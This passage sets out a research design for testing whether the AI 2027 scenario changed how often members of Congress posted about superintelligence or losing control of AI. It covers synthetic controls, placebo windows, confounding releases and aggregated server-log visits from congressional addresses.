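No published study appears to have applied an event study, an interrupted time series or a synthetic control to *AI 2027*. Share prices can't isolate its effect, because tariffs announced the evening before overwhelmed other influences on the market. A study of Congress would need an outcome that can change quickly, so social media posts and newsletters would be better than hearings. A researcher could measure the weekly share of members' posts about AI that mention superintelligence or losing control of AI. Using a share rather than a count would reduce distortion from the tariff news, which probably crowded out AI posts of every kind.

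The researcher could estimate the expected path with a synthetic control built from posts on related subjects, such as deepfakes, cybersecurity and chip exports. The weights should be based on posts from January 2024 to 18 March 2025, the day before METR published its result on the length of tasks AI can do. The main window would run from 3 to 15 April, ending the day before OpenAI released o3. Because this window is short and Congress was in recess for part of April, finding no effect would be evidence only against a fast one. A second window could run until 21 May, the day before Anthropic released Claude Opus 4, but o3 could also explain any rise that appeared only after 16 April.

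The researcher would create placebo dates by moving the main window back one week at a time. With 60 placebo dates, the result would pass the 5% standard only if no more than two showed a rise at least as large as the real one. The researcher should also repeat the test on later dates when the scenario reached new audiences amid different news, such as Kokotajlo's *New York Times* podcast interview on 15 May and the 80,000 Hours video in July.

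The AI Futures Project's server logs, if it kept them, may provide further evidence. Computers in House and Senate offices have connected to the internet through recognisable network addresses, which volunteers once used to spot anonymous Wikipedia edits made from Congress. The group could publish weekly totals of visits from those addresses without identifying anyone. The totals would miss phones and home computers, but they would show roughly when the scenario reached Capitol Hill. If posts about losing control of AI began to rise before the visits did, the website could not have started that rise, though a briefing or an early draft still might have.
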